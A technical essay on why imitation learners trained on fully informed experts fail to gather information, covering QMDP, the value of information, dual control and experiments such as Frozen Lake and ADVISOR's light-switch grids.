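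Adding the wait exposes the error. QMDP scores waiting at 9.5 because it assumes that the agent will lose 0.5 and then know which door to open. The agent learns nothing by waiting, so it waits forever. After 90 turns it has lost 45, as much as it would lose on average by opening a door at random. Action averaging still opens a door at once. Value averaging can therefore do much better or much worse than action averaging, depending on whether the delaying action with the smallest penalty also provides information.

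The source of the error is the order in which the rule averages and maximises. For any belief,

maxₐ Σₛ b(s) Q*(s, a) ≤ Σₛ b(s) maxₐ Q*(s, a).

The left side is the value of choosing one action for all the states, and the right side is the value of choosing separately in each. With only the two doors available, the left side is −45 and the right side is 10. QMDP evaluates the present choice as on the left and all later choices as on the right. It therefore never underestimates an action, and it overestimates those that leave an uncertain choice for later.

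If the current choice is the last, an action's score equals its expected reward, so QMDP is optimal. If the agent has to end the episode now, it takes the exit for a reward of 2, so averaging values selects the safe option, which averaging actions misses.

Cai and colleagues proved that action averaging can lose reward even in a problem with a single decision, two states, two observations and two actions. They measure how informative the observations are by a number g, which is 1 when the observation identifies the state and close to 0 when it reveals almost nothing about the state. For any g and ε between 0 and 1, they construct a problem with rewards between 0 and 1 in which the best-fitting imitator falls short of the best policy by at least (1 − ε)(1 − g)/4. With g = 0.2, the shortfall can be almost 0.2. This holds even with infinite data, other ways of collecting it and a wide choice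 of measures for the mismatch. The agent has no option to look in these problems, so this loss is separate from the loss caused by not looking. An imitator with access to the average values would avoid it, because the problem has only one decision.

### Action voting and card play

*Action voting*, a rule from robot navigation, also averages actions. It is the majority vote described earlier, except that the robot weights the states by a belief it computes as it goes, instead of by their proportions in the training data. It never selects a look that is worse than some other action in every state, because such a look gets no votes.

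Cassandra, Kaelbling and Kurien (1996), in *Acting Uncertainty*, compared heuristic strategies for mobile robots in simulation and on a real robot. They used heuristics because computing the optimal policy is intractable in general. Action voting and QMDP take little computation because they need only a solution to the problem with the state known, plus a belief about the current state.

Card-playing programs have used value averaging under the name *averaging over clairvoyance*. Matthew Ginsberg's bridge program GIB dealt the unseen cards at random many times, consistent with the bidding and play so far. It solved each deal as if all the cards were face up, then chose the card with the best average result.

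Suppose the declarer needs to capture a missing queen, which each opponent is equally likely to hold. The declarer can capture it from either opponent but has to guess who has it. Guessing now succeeds in half of the deals. Playing some other card first appears to succeed in all of them, because the solver plays out each deal with the queen's location visible and so always captures it later. The program therefore puts off the guess for as long as it can. This is often good bridge, since the cards played in the meantime may show who has the queen. But the program gives no extra value to a card that would force the opponents to reveal this. Ian Frank and David Basin called the underlying error *strategy fusion*, because it combines plans for different deals into one plan that a player can't follow without knowing which deal is the real one.

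### Training on the expert's values

Choudhury and colleagues introduced value averaging to imitation learning. Their expert, which they call a *clairvoyant oracle*, sees the whole map. In each training run, a mixture of the imitator and the oracle acts up to a randomly chosen moment. The system then takes a random action, and the oracle completes the episode. The imitator learns to predict the reward from that action onwards, given its history and the action. When it acts alone, it takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

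As with squared error in the previous section, the best prediction is the average over the hidden states that fit the history. Choudhury and colleagues prove that the imitator in effect copies a *hallucinating oracle*, which computes the belief over possible maps and averages the clairvoyant oracle's values under that belief. They point out that this method is QMDP. Training lets the imitator avoid computing the belief, which would be impractical when the hidden state is an entire map.

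They applied the method to searches for a flight path, where the imitator decides which point of a partly explored graph to examine next. The search can advance only by examining points, and each examination reveals something about the obstacles, so the rewarded action also gathers information. In one test, a wall with a single gap stood between the start and the goal. When the gap could be anywhere along the wall, the imitator learned to head for the centre and then search along the wall. When the gap was at the bottom in 70% of cases and at the top in the rest, it went to the bottom first. In a simulated canyon, the imitator found a path for a helicopter after examining 18 points. A greedy search needed 142, and A*, a standard search algorithm, needed 2,531.

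An imitator can also learn to look when information is itself the reward. In *Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning*, Choudhury, Kapoor and colleagues trained robots to map unknown surroundings, with a reward for the amount of surface their sensors covered. The oracle already has the map, but it still visits good viewpoints because doing so earns the reward. If the robot can move freely between viewpoints, imitating the oracle's immediate rewards is enough to guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible average return, minus terms for learning errors. The proof uses the fact that the expected gain from a viewpoint never increases as the robot sees more. It does not cover robots that can travel only a limited distance, although the method also did well in tests with that limit. The trained policies beat hand-designed rules on most sets of maps, but not on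 simulated forests with randomly scattered trees.

The method has trouble when looking is a separate action with no reward of its own. Choudhury and colleagues describe a robot trapped in a dark room and penalized for every step until it escapes. Flipping a light switch would show it where the door is, but the oracle always leads it straight towards the door and has no reason to touch the switch. They conclude that the robot would learn a blind search that takes a long time to find the door, and they cite Littman and colleagues' warning that QMDP policies do not take actions to gain information.

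A small version shows how this can happen even though value averaging leads to listening in the tiger problem. Suppose the room is a corridor with the door equally likely to be five steps to the left or five to the right, and the switch is within reach. Each step and each flip costs 1. After flipping the switch, the robot needs five steps, so the switch scores −6. A step to the left leaves the door either four or six steps away, or five on average, so it also scores −6, as do a step to the right and standing still. The robot therefore has no reason to prefer the switch, even though flipping it and then walking to the door really would cost 6, while walking to one end in the dark, and then to the other if the door isn't there, would cost 10 on average.

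## What a look is worth to the one who lacks the information

Knowing where the door is saves the robot in the dark corridor five steps on average, so the light switch is worth flipping if that takes fewer than five steps. Decision theorists call this saving the *value of information*. Howard (1966) held in *Information Value Theory* that an analyst can calculate the value of removing or reducing any uncertainty by considering the probabilities and the economic consequences together.

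### Perfect and imperfect information

Let b(s) be the agent's belief, and let u(a, s) be the return from making the final choice a when the hidden state is s, leaving out the price of any looks. The value of perfect information is what the agent gains from choosing separately in each state instead of making one choice for all of them:

VPI = Σₛ b(s) maxₐ u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ b(s) u(a, s).

For the two doors, the value of perfect information is 10 − (−45) = 55. If the agent can also leave for a reward of 2, the expected reward of its best uninformed choice rises from −45 to 2, and the value of perfect information falls to 10 − 2 = 8.

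Most looks reduce uncertainty without removing it. Suppose a look produces observation o with probability Pr(o), after which the belief is bₒ. Its value is

VI = Σₒ Pr(o) maxₐ Σₛ bₒ(s) u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ b(s) u(a, s).

With hearing that is 85% accurate, an agent that listens once and then opens the door away from the sound expects 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, compared with −45 if it opens a door without listening. One sound is therefore worth 38.5, or 37.5 after the penalty of 1 for listening. No observation can be worth more than perfect information, and de Neufville, in *Information Gathering as a Strategy*, teaches engineers to use the value of perfect information as an upper bound on the value of a test.

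*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) defines the value of a particular piece of information as the gain from learning it and changing one's choice accordingly. The value of the look is the average of these gains over everything the agent might learn. Suppose the agent was about to open the left door. If it learns that the tiger is on the right, it opens the left door anyway and gains nothing. If it learns that the tiger is on the left, it switches doors and receives 10 instead of −100, a gain of 110. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 55 again.

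The loss from taking a look can be subtracted from the look's value only if both are in the same units. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug. The director can measure the benefit of the right decision in patients cured, and can measure much of the loss from further trials by how they change the number of trial patients cured. In the tiger problem, the value and the loss are both measured in reward.

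Two common measures of what information is worth are the highest price the agent would pay for it and the rise in expected utility from using it. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, in a problem with a single numerical outcome, the two measures rank sources of information identically only when utility is linear or exponential. An agent that maximises its average return has linear utility, so the two measures are equal here.

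### Why free information cannot hurt

The value of a free look is never negative for a single decision-maker. Let a₀ be the best choice without looking. Whatever the agent observes, it can still choose a₀, so

maxₐ Σₛ bₒ(s) u(a, s) ≥ Σₛ bₒ(s) u(a₀, s).

We then average both sides over the possible observations, weighting each by its probability. The beliefs bₒ average to the original belief b, so the right side becomes Σₛ b(s) u(a₀, s), which is what the agent expects to get without looking. The value of the look is zero exactly when a₀ is still among the best choices after every possible observation.

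Kaelbling and colleagues express the same fact geometrically. The average return of any fixed plan is a linear function of the belief, and the best achievable return is the upper surface of these functions, which is convex. If b is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door returns 110b − 100 on average and opening the left door returns 10 − 110b. The higher of the two lines at each b forms a V that falls from 10 at both ends to −45 at b = 0.5. A look raises or lowers b without changing its average, so the average height on the V can only rise or stay the same.

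The proof assumes that the agent updates its belief correctly. If it believes its hearing is 85% accurate but its microphones are wired the wrong way round, listening will lead it to the tiger. The proof also assumes that nobody else changes their behaviour because of what the agent learns. Suppose two farmers want to sign an agreement to share their losses if hail strikes one of their fields. If, before signing, they learn from a reliable public forecast which field it will strike, the farmer with the safe field has no reason to sign, so both might have preferred to have no forecast.

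### The same look for the expert and the imitator

The informed expert assigns probability 1 to the true state. Both terms in the formula for VPI then equal the return of the best action in that state, so the VPI is zero and no observation can change the expert's choice. With perfect hearing, listening therefore has a net value of −1 to the expert, compared with 54 to the imitator. The recordings contain only the choices the expert made by its own calculation.

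The expert's recordings don't depend on how much a look is worth to the imitator. If finding the gold gains G and meeting the tiger loses L, the value of perfect information at even odds is (G + L)/2. With G = 10, this is 5 if the tiger is harmless (L = 0), 55 if L = 100 and 505 if L = 1,000. An imitator trained on the recordings is the same in all three tasks.

The price of listening leaves no trace either. At a penalty of 60, the two-door agent would do better to guess than to listen, and at a penalty of 1 it should certainly listen. The expert doesn't listen in either case. Because it never listens, its recordings also contain no evidence of how accurate the imitator's hearing is. An engineer who has only the recordings therefore cannot calculate whether the imitator ought to listen. (A later section considers whether a learner that infers the expert's goals can recover the stakes.)

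### Unavoidable and avoidable loss

The imitator could not match the expert's return even with ideal training, because it has to pay for information that the expert already has. Let π* be the best policy open to the imitator. The distance between the expert and the averaged policy then splits in two:

J(πᴱ) − J(π̄) = [J(πᴱ) − J(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π̄)].

The first bracket is the unavoidable loss, which no training method can remove without giving the imitator better sensors or other actions. The second bracket is the *avoidable loss*, which comes from imitating the expert when a better policy was available.

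Vuorio and colleagues give the imitator's return in the tiger problem as −45γ and the return from listening first as 10γ − 1. Without discounting (γ = 1), the expert earns 10, listening first earns 9 and the imitator earns −45, so the unavoidable loss is 1 and the avoidable loss is 54. In the lighthouse corridor with N = 10 and a view of one cell, the expert needs 10 steps, the best uninformed walk 19 and the averaged policy 91, so 9 of the extra steps are unavoidable and 72 are avoidable.

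The avoidable loss can exceed the value of looking, because the averaged policy may also choose badly among the remaining actions. In the earlier case, where the tiger was on the left 70% of the time, the return was −36.2 for the averaged policy, −23 for always opening the right door and 9 for listening first. Of the avoidable loss of 45.2, 32 comes from not listening and 13.2 comes from sometimes opening the left door when the right door is the better choice.

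Opening a door at random instead of leaving can account for more of the avoidable loss than failing to listen. With even odds and an exit worth 2, listening first earns 7 more than leaving, and leaving earns 47 more than opening a door at random. An imitator that learned to leave but never to listen would therefore recover 47 of the 54 it could have avoided losing.

### Listening with imperfect hearing

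With hearing that is 85% accurate, the agent also has to decide when to stop listening. Bayes' rule is simplest here in terms of odds, the probability that the tiger is on the left divided by the probability that it is on the right. The odds start at 1. Each sound from the left multiplies them by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67, and each sound from the right divides them by the same number. A sound from one side therefore cancels a sound from the other, and only the lead matters, meaning how many more sounds have come from one side. With a lead of n, the probability that the tiger is on the leading side is

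P = 1 / (1 + (0.15/0.85)ⁿ).

Suppose the agent listens until the lead reaches n and then opens the other door. Each sound raises the lead of the tiger's true side by 1 with probability 0.85 and lowers it by 1 with probability 0.15, so this lead grows by 0.7 per sound on average. When the agent stops, the lead of the true side is n with probability P and −n with probability 1 − P, so its average is n(2P − 1). The average number of sounds is therefore n(2P − 1)/0.7. For n = 3, P is 0.9945 and the agent listens 4.24 times on average.

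Raiffa and Schlaifer measure every plan against the return of someone who always makes the best choice for the true state, which in this task is the informed expert's 10. They call the shortfall *opportunity loss*. It is the penalty for looking plus the expected loss from a wrong final choice. Opening the wrong door loses 110 compared with opening the right one.

| Lead required | Probability of choosing the safe door | Average cost of listening | Average loss from the wrong door | Average return |
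|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open at once) | 0.5 | 0 | 55 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 16.5 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 2.68 | 3.32 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.9945 | 4.24 | 0.60 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.9990 | 5.70 | 0.11 | 4.2 |

A lead of three sounds is best. Compared with stopping at a lead of two, waiting for a lead of three adds about 1.6 to the average loss from listening but reduces the average loss from opening the wrong door by 2.7. Waiting for a lead of four adds another 1.5 to the first loss and reduces the second by only 0.5.

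An agent that considers only one more sound at a time would stop listening much too early. Suppose it has heard one sound from the left. Opening the right door is then worth −6.5. With probability 0.745, a second sound also comes from the left, and opening the right door is worth 6.7. With probability 0.255, it comes from the right, the belief returns to 0.5, and opening either door is worth −45. The average is still −6.5, because the right door remains among the best choices whichever side the second sound comes from. The second sound is valuable only because the agent can go on to hear a third. An agent that compares opening now with listening once more and then opening misses that value, so it opens now, for an overall return of −7.5.

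The freedom to stop when the evidence is clear also has value. Suppose the agent must instead fix the number of sounds in advance and then follow the majority. Under Raiffa and Schlaifer's bound, it should never give up more by listening than it expects to lose by choosing at once, which rules out more than 55 sounds. Each calculation can tighten the bound. With five sounds, the expected loss from the wrong door is 2.9, so more than two further sounds cannot raise the average return. Five is the best fixed number, with an average return of 2.1. Waiting for a lead of three raises that return by 3.1, because the agent can stop early when the first sounds agree.

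Kaelbling and colleagues found that a lead of two is optimal in their original version, where a new game starts after each door is opened and later rewards count for less. Restarting makes waiting for a larger lead less worthwhile, because every extra sound delays the next game. If opening a door takes one turn, a lead of two earns about 1.08 per turn even without discounting, while a lead of three earns about 0.98. When they reduced the accuracy of hearing to 65%, the optimal lead in their version rose to five. In the single game, the same reduction raises the optimal lead to four, with an average return of −9.8.

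Worse hearing makes less of the gap avoidable:

| Accuracy of hearing | Best return open to the imitator | Unavoidable loss | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 1 | 54 |
| 85% | 5.2 | 4.8 | 50.2 |
| 65% | −9.8 | 19.8 | 35.2 |
| 50% | −45 | 55 | 0 |

The expert earns 10 and the averaged policy earns −45 in every row, because neither of them listens. The gap between them is therefore always 55, and an engineer who measured it would not learn how much of the gap better training could close.

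### Where the averaged action is the best action

In one class of control problems, the avoidable loss is zero. Suppose a boat is x metres from the centre line of a channel. A correction u moves it to x + u, with a penalty of (x + u)² + ru², where r is the weight on effort. An expert that knows x minimises this penalty with u = −x/(1 + r).

An imitator knows only that x has mean m and variance σ². Its expected cost is (m + u)² + σ² + ru², which is lowest at u = −m/(1 + r). An imitator trained with squared error learns this action, because it is the mean of the expert's corrections. Its expected cost still exceeds the expert's by σ²/(1 + r), which it cannot avoid without learning more about x. If it were instead trained to draw its correction at random from the expert's possible corrections, the excess would be twice as large.

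Unlike the mean steering angle at the post, the mean correction here is a sensible compromise between two candidates because the loss is quadratic.

Over many steps, an imitator might still want to steer in a way that improves its later estimates of x. In this problem it can't. Suppose random currents add noise of variance W to each movement, and the boat's position sensor has noise of variance V. If both kinds of noise are Gaussian and the current belief has variance p, the variance p′ after the next reading satisfies

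1/p′ = 1/(p + W) + 1/V.

The correction u does not appear in this formula. The agent knows how far its own correction moved the boat and can subtract it, so every correction leaves the agent equally uncertain about the position. A deliberate look would take effort and add no information. The best policy is to estimate the position and apply the expert's rule as if the estimate were correct. Control engineers call this *certainty equivalence*. It holds in any number of dimensions if the dynamics and sensor readings are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic.

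### Dual control

Certainty equivalence can fail when actions affect what the agent will learn. Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control theorist, began the study of such problems in 1960 under the name *dual control*. *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023) traces to his work the *dual effect*, in which a control action changes the state of the system and thereby changes what the controller can infer about the parts it cannot observe. Feldbaum called acting to learn *probing*, and probes are looks in the sense used here.

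Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse later connected the two ideas in a theorem. They stated that, for linear dynamics and quadratic costs, certainty equivalence holds if and only if the controller's actions do not affect the covariance of its estimation errors, the many-dimensional version of p above. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts that Derpich and Yüksel found a flaw in the proof of the "only if" half and constructed systems in which actions do affect the errors but a certainty-equivalent controller is still optimal. So even when a controller can influence its future estimates, doing so may not be worthwhile.

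The boat would have a reason to probe if its position sensor worked better in some parts of the channel than in others. V would then depend on the boat's position, and steering towards where the sensor worked better would improve the next estimate.

Another common reason to probe is that the controller doesn't know how strongly its actions affect the system. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses a linear system with a single state variable to illustrate this. In a simple version, a control u moves the state from x to x + bu plus noise of variance V, and the controller believes that b has mean μ and variance σ². After the controller sees the result, its new variance σ′² satisfies

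1/σ′² = 1/σ² + u²/V.

This time u does appear. A larger action reveals more about b, and an action of zero reveals nothing.

A certainty-equivalent controller ignores its uncertainty and uses u = −x/μ, which may overshoot badly if b is larger than expected. A controller that minimises the expected squared distance after the next step uses u = −μx/(μ² + σ²), which is more cautious because it shrinks as σ² grows. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* points out that such caution can prevent learning entirely, since a very uncertain controller acts very little and so stays uncertain. The cautious rule is optimal when only one step remains, because the controller cannot use what it learns later. With more steps left, the controller must also account for the value of information.

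*A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020) describes the aim as an optimal balance between probing and caution, and notes that environmental scientists study the same problem under the name *adaptive management*. Dynamic programming can find this balance in principle, but many practical methods are approximations without performance guarantees. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* had to average over random samples to calculate the optimal control, even for two steps of the single-variable system.

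In an extreme case, b is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the controller doesn't know which way its control moves the system. The state starts 10 units from the target, there is no noise, and the penalty after each step is the squared distance from the target. An expert that knows b moves the state straight to the target and incurs no penalty. Its action is −10 in one case and +10 in the other, so an imitator trained with squared error learns the mean, which is zero. The imitator therefore never moves the state, never finds out which way the control works, and incurs a penalty of 100 at every step.

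A first push of 0.1 would leave the system 9.9 or 10.1 units from the target and reveal the direction, so the second push could reach the target exactly. The total cost would average 100.01 however long the task lasted. Over ten steps, the imitator's total cost is 1,000. About 100 of this is unavoidable, and the other 900 comes from never making the small push.

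## Crossings with a hidden hazard

An agent can often avoid a hidden hazard without finding out where it is. Warrington and colleagues use a frozen lake as their example. An agent that knows where the ice is weak can walk straight across, but one that doesn't should go around by the shore. Their imitator learned to walk straight across.

### Two lanes across the ice

Suppose two lanes lead across a lake, and one has weak ice. Each lane is equally likely to be the weak one. An agent loses 2 points if it crosses safely, 100 if it falls in, and 10 if it walks round the shore. Before setting out, it can give up 1 more point to prod the ice and learn which lane is weak.

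| Plan | Average return |
|---|---|
| Informed expert: cross by the sound lane | −2 |
| Imitator: cross by either lane at random | 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−100) = −51 |
| Walk round | −10 |
| Prod, then cross by the sound lane | −3 |

The expert never prods or walks round, because it has a better action whichever lane is weak, so the imitator never does either. The gap between the imitator and the expert is 49, of which 1 is unavoidable and 48 avoidable. Walking round would recover 41 of the 48, and prodding would recover the other 7 as well.

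If prodding carries a penalty of p, an agent that prods first gets a return of −(p + 2). The detour is therefore better when p is above 8, the value of perfect information in this task. A harsher penalty for falling in doesn't change this figure, because a sensible agent never crosses without prodding first. If that penalty were 1,000, the imitator's average return would drop to −501, while the returns for walking round and for prodding would stay at −10 and −3. With the original penalty but no path round the shore, the best uninformed choice would be to cross at random, and prodding would be worth up to 49.

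Crossing blind is less dangerous when there are more lanes. With n lanes, one of them weak, the imitator falls in with probability 1/n and has an average return of −2 − 98/n. This holds however the expert chooses among the sound lanes, because the imitator's choice is independent of where the weak ice is. With 10 lanes the imitator averages −11.8, which is worse than walking round. With 20 lanes it averages −6.9, which is better than walking round but worse than prodding. Beyond 98 lanes, prodding lowers the average return and the imitator's policy is the best one available to it, so an engineer who tested it only on lakes that wide would find nothing wrong.

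### Lakes with no sound lane

Now suppose both lanes are weak on a fraction r of the lakes in the training data, and the expert walks round those lakes. On the rest, one lane is weak, as before. All the lakes look the same to the imitator until it prods, and one prod now shows the condition of both lanes.

The averaged policy walks round with probability r and takes each lane with probability (1 − r)/2. When it crosses, its lane is sound with probability (1 − r)/2, because a sound lane must exist and the imitator must happen to pick it. Crossing therefore returns

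−2 · (1 − r)/2 − 100 · (1 + r)/2 = −51 − 49r

on average, and the imitator's overall return is

−10r + (1 − r)(−51 − 49r) = −51 − 8r + 49r².

| Lakes with both lanes weak | How often the imitator walks round | Imitator | Always walking round | Prodding first | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −51 | −10 | −3 | −2 |
| 10% | 10% | −51.3 | −10 | −3.8 | −2.8 |
| 50% | 50% | −42.8 | −10 | −7 | −6 |
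| 90% | 90% | −18.5 | −10 | −10.2 | −9.2 |

Walking round beats crossing without prodding in every row, so an agent that can't prod should always walk round. The imitator walks round only with the probability it assigns to both lanes being weak. Its detours also don't match the lakes where both lanes are weak. When half the lakes have two weak lanes, half of its detours are on lakes where the expert would have crossed, and half of its crossings are on lakes with no safe way over.

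Adding a few such lakes to the training data slightly lowers the imitator's return, because the extra danger of crossing outweighs the benefit of the occasional detour. Always taking the most probable action helps only if these lakes are common. Once r passes one third, the detour becomes the most probable action and the return jumps to −10. At r = 0.3, the agent still crosses every time and averages −65.7, compared with −49.0 for the averaged policy.

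As with the tigers, the imitator copies the proportions in its training data. If engineers record the expert in midwinter, when 10% of lakes have two weak lanes, and use the imitator in spring, when 90% do, the imitator still walks round 10% of the time and its average return falls to −86.6. An agent that prodded first would need no new training, because it would find out the condition of each lake.

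### The Frozen Lake experiment

In the lake test that Warrington and colleagues published in 2021, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a small grid. The reward is −2 for each move, 20 for reaching the goal and −100 for stepping on a patch of weak ice. The patch lies in one of the nine interior squares, chosen at random. The expert receives a short list of numbers that includes the patch's position, while the trainee receives a noisy 42-by-42-pixel image that doesn't show the patch. Because no action reveals the patch in advance, the experiment tests whether the trainee learns the safe option but can't test whether it learns to gather information.

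The expert was trained by reinforcement learning with access to the full state and took about 80,000 moves to converge. The trainee then learned to imitate the expert using DAgger and converged almost immediately to a policy that crosses the ice directly.

| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Informed expert | 10.66 |
| Walking round the edge | 4 |
| Imitator | −26.6 |

These returns fit a five-by-five grid with the start and the goal in the middle of opposite edges. The straight line across takes four moves and returns 20 − 8 = 12. The patch lies on this line in three of its nine possible positions, and the expert then steps around it in six moves for a return of 8, so the expert's average return is 10.67. Going around the edge takes eight moves and returns 4. An agent that always goes straight gets 12 in two thirds of episodes. In the other third it falls into the patch after one, two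 or three moves, for an average return of −104. Its overall average is −26.7, almost exactly the trainee's result.

The risk at each step is small. On this layout, the patch is in the next square with probability 1/9 at the start, 1/8 after one safe move and 1/7 after two. In most of the remaining cases, the patch is off the line and the expert goes straight on, so most of its labels at each square are to go straight on. A trainee that does so at all three steps has a one in three chance of falling in. The expert's labels don't reflect this risk, because the expert never takes it.

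The unavoidable loss is 6.7 and the avoidable loss is 30.6. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the trainee's images could in principle have recovered the 30.6, but it did not reach a good policy within the experiment's budget of about 400,000 moves. A version whose estimator of future reward could see the full state during training also failed to reach one. The images caused the difficulty. When Warrington and colleagues replaced them with a list giving only the agent's position, reinforcement learning soon found the way round the edge, even though the weak ice was still hidden.

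### Changing the expert

Warrington and colleagues propose adaptive asymmetric DAgger (A2D), which changes the expert as well as the trainee. In each round, the system first collects runs, mostly or entirely under the trainee's control. It then adjusts the expert by reinforcement learning, judging the expert's choices by the reward they would bring if the trainee took over afterwards. Finally, the trainee imitates the adjusted expert. The expert gains nothing from a shortcut that the trainee can't follow safely, so the expert itself learns to go round the lake.

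On Frozen Lake, A2D learned from images to go around the ice, in about as many moves as ordinary reinforcement learning needed with the full state. It was the only method that reliably found the best policy on both of the paper's grids. The divergence between expert and trainee fell towards zero, but stayed high in ordinary imitation. Some settings needed careful tuning, and when one of them was too high, the trainee's probability of stepping onto the ice could rise again long after it had found the safe route.

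*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) also trains the two together, but it subtracts a penalty from the teacher's reward based on how far the student's actions differ from the teacher's. In the two-lane lake, such a penalty could lead an expert to look. Suppose the penalty is λ times the divergence. If the expert crosses directly, the student can only guess the lane, so the divergence is log 2 and the expert's total is −2 − 0.693λ. If the expert prods first, the student sees the result and can copy everything that follows, so the total is −3. For λ above about 1.44, the expert does better to prod, although it learns nothing from prodding. This compares only the end points of training. If the student starts out never prodding, the expert would at first be penalized for prodding too.

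Both methods need an expert that training can change. Weihs and colleagues point out that their experts are fixed, so A2D doesn't apply to them. It also doesn't apply to any route planner that engineers use without modifying it.

### Crossing in the dark

Weihs and colleagues built a direct test of looking for information, also published in 2021. An agent must cross a grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. In one family of tasks, rivers of lava cross the grid, and touching the lava ends the episode. In the other, the obstacles are walls, and walking into one only wastes time. The agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of cells and has a memory.

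In the dark versions, the agent sees nothing until it presses a light switch, which is one of its available actions. The expert is a shortest-path program with a map of the whole grid. It always gives the next step of the best route, whether or not the light is on, and never says to press the switch. The agent imitating it therefore receives perfect directions while seeing only darkness.

Pressing the switch lowers the reward only slightly. An agent that reaches the goal receives a reward of 1 minus the fraction of the allowed steps it used, and one that doesn't receives 0. The limit is four times the number of cells in the grid, so one press lowers the reward by 0.0004 on a grid of 25 by 25, where the limit is 2,500 steps, and by 0.0011 on a grid of 15 by 15. Even this small loss makes pressing worse than walking for someone who already knows the way, so the proof that looking gets zero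 probability applies.

One kind of switch turns the light on for the rest of the episode. The other, a faulty switch, lights the grid for a single step, so the agent has to keep pressing it or remember what it saw. The table gives average rewards after a million training steps. To compare the methods fairly, Weihs and colleagues trained each one with 50 random settings and estimated the score of the best of ten settings.

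| Task | Grid | Best pure imitation | Reward learning alone | Best fixed combination | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, always lit | 25 × 25 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Lava, light stays on | 15 × 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Lava, light lasts one step | 9 × 9 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Walls, always lit | 25 × 25 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Walls, light stays on | 25 × 25 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
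| Walls, light lasts one step | 15 × 15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The cleanest comparison is between the lit wall grid and the dark one where the light stays on once pressed, because they are the same size. Imitation scores 0.96 on the lit grid and 0.11 on the dark one, although a single press would turn the dark task into the lit one. On the lava grids, its score drops from 0.88 to 0, even though the dark grid is smaller and has fewer rivers. The wall scores stay above zero partly because an agent can sometimes reach the goal by chance in the dark, which is nearly impossible among lava.

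The scores measure reward, not how often an agent pressed the switch. The expert never presses the switch, so its own runs contain only dark observations. An imitator trained on those runs would also be handicapped by having no examples of how to use the light.

Reward learning alone did no better, so an engineer could not solve these tasks by discarding the expert. An agent that knows nothing has to press the switch and then find its way across by trial and error before it earns any reward. Reward learning failed on the large lava grid even with the light on. But Mammadov and colleagues found in 2026 that reward learning by the student alone beat every other baseline they tried on two different tasks, Corners and TunnelVision. A method that added an imitation term to the reward did badly in their tests, because the term encouraged actions that were poor choices given what the student could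 see.

ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues propose, changes the balance between imitation and reward from one situation to the next. It trains a second copy of the policy by imitation only, and checks how well that copy predicts the expert. In situation s, the imitation loss gets the weight

w(s) = exp(−α · KL(πᴱ ‖ copy)),

and the reward loss gets 1 − w(s). Here α is a setting that they drew from 4, 8, 16 and 32. If the expert always takes one definite action and the copy gives it probability p, the divergence is −log p and the weight is simply p^α. With α = 4, the weight is 0.96 at p = 0.99 and 0.06 at p = 0.5. In the dark, the copy can't predict which way the expert will go, so reward takes over and the agent is free to try the switch. Once the light is on, the copy predicts well and the agent learns the route from the expert. Reaching the goal then gives it a reason to press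 the switch next time.

On the large wall grid, ADVISOR scored 0.45 in the dark and 0.41 in the light. Darkness apparently did not lower its performance, which suggests it had learned to use the switch. But its scores in the light were well below those of plain imitation. A variant that also learned from recorded expert runs reached 0.96 on the lit lava grid but 0 on the dark one where the light stays on once switched on. No method in the comparison did well both with and without the light.

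Starting with imitation removed ADVISOR's advantage. When Weihs and colleagues trained the agent by imitation first and switched to ADVISOR later, it scored 0 on the dark lava grid and between 0.07 and 0.09 on the dark wall grid, in both cases with a light that stays on. The likely reason is that the first phase drives the probability of pressing the switch towards zero, so the agent presses it too rarely in the second phase to discover that pressing increases its reward. Pure imitation followed by pure reward learning, a common method, also failed, scoring 0 and 0.10 on the same two grids.

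### Slowing down where the view is blocked

A driver who approaches a parked truck can't see whether someone is about to step out from behind it. Slowing down is safe because a slow car can stop in a short distance. It also lets the driver gather information, since it gives them time to see what emerges before it is too late to react.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a simulated expert that drives this way. Before it reaches the obstruction, it brakes at 2 metres per second squared until it has slowed to 4 metres per second. If a pedestrian appears, it reacts after half a second and then brakes at up to 8 metres per second squared. With that reaction time and maximum braking, the car needs 3 metres to stop from 4 metres per second and just over 19 metres to stop from 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres per hour). If the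 car normally drives at 14 metres per second and passes 10 metres of obstruction at the lower speed, slowing down adds about six seconds to the trip, including the time to speed up again.

An expert that knew whether a pedestrian was behind the truck would slow down only when one was. Suppose it approaches at 4 metres per second if someone is there and at 14 if nobody is, and an imitator learns its speed by minimising squared error. If half the training runs include a pedestrian, the imitator approaches at 9 metres per second and needs almost 10 metres to stop. If a tenth do, it approaches at 13 and needs about 17. As with the detour round the lake, the imitator is cautious in proportion to how often the hazard appeared in training. It should instead weigh a six-second delay against the harm of hitting someone, and for any plausible weights it would slow down every time.

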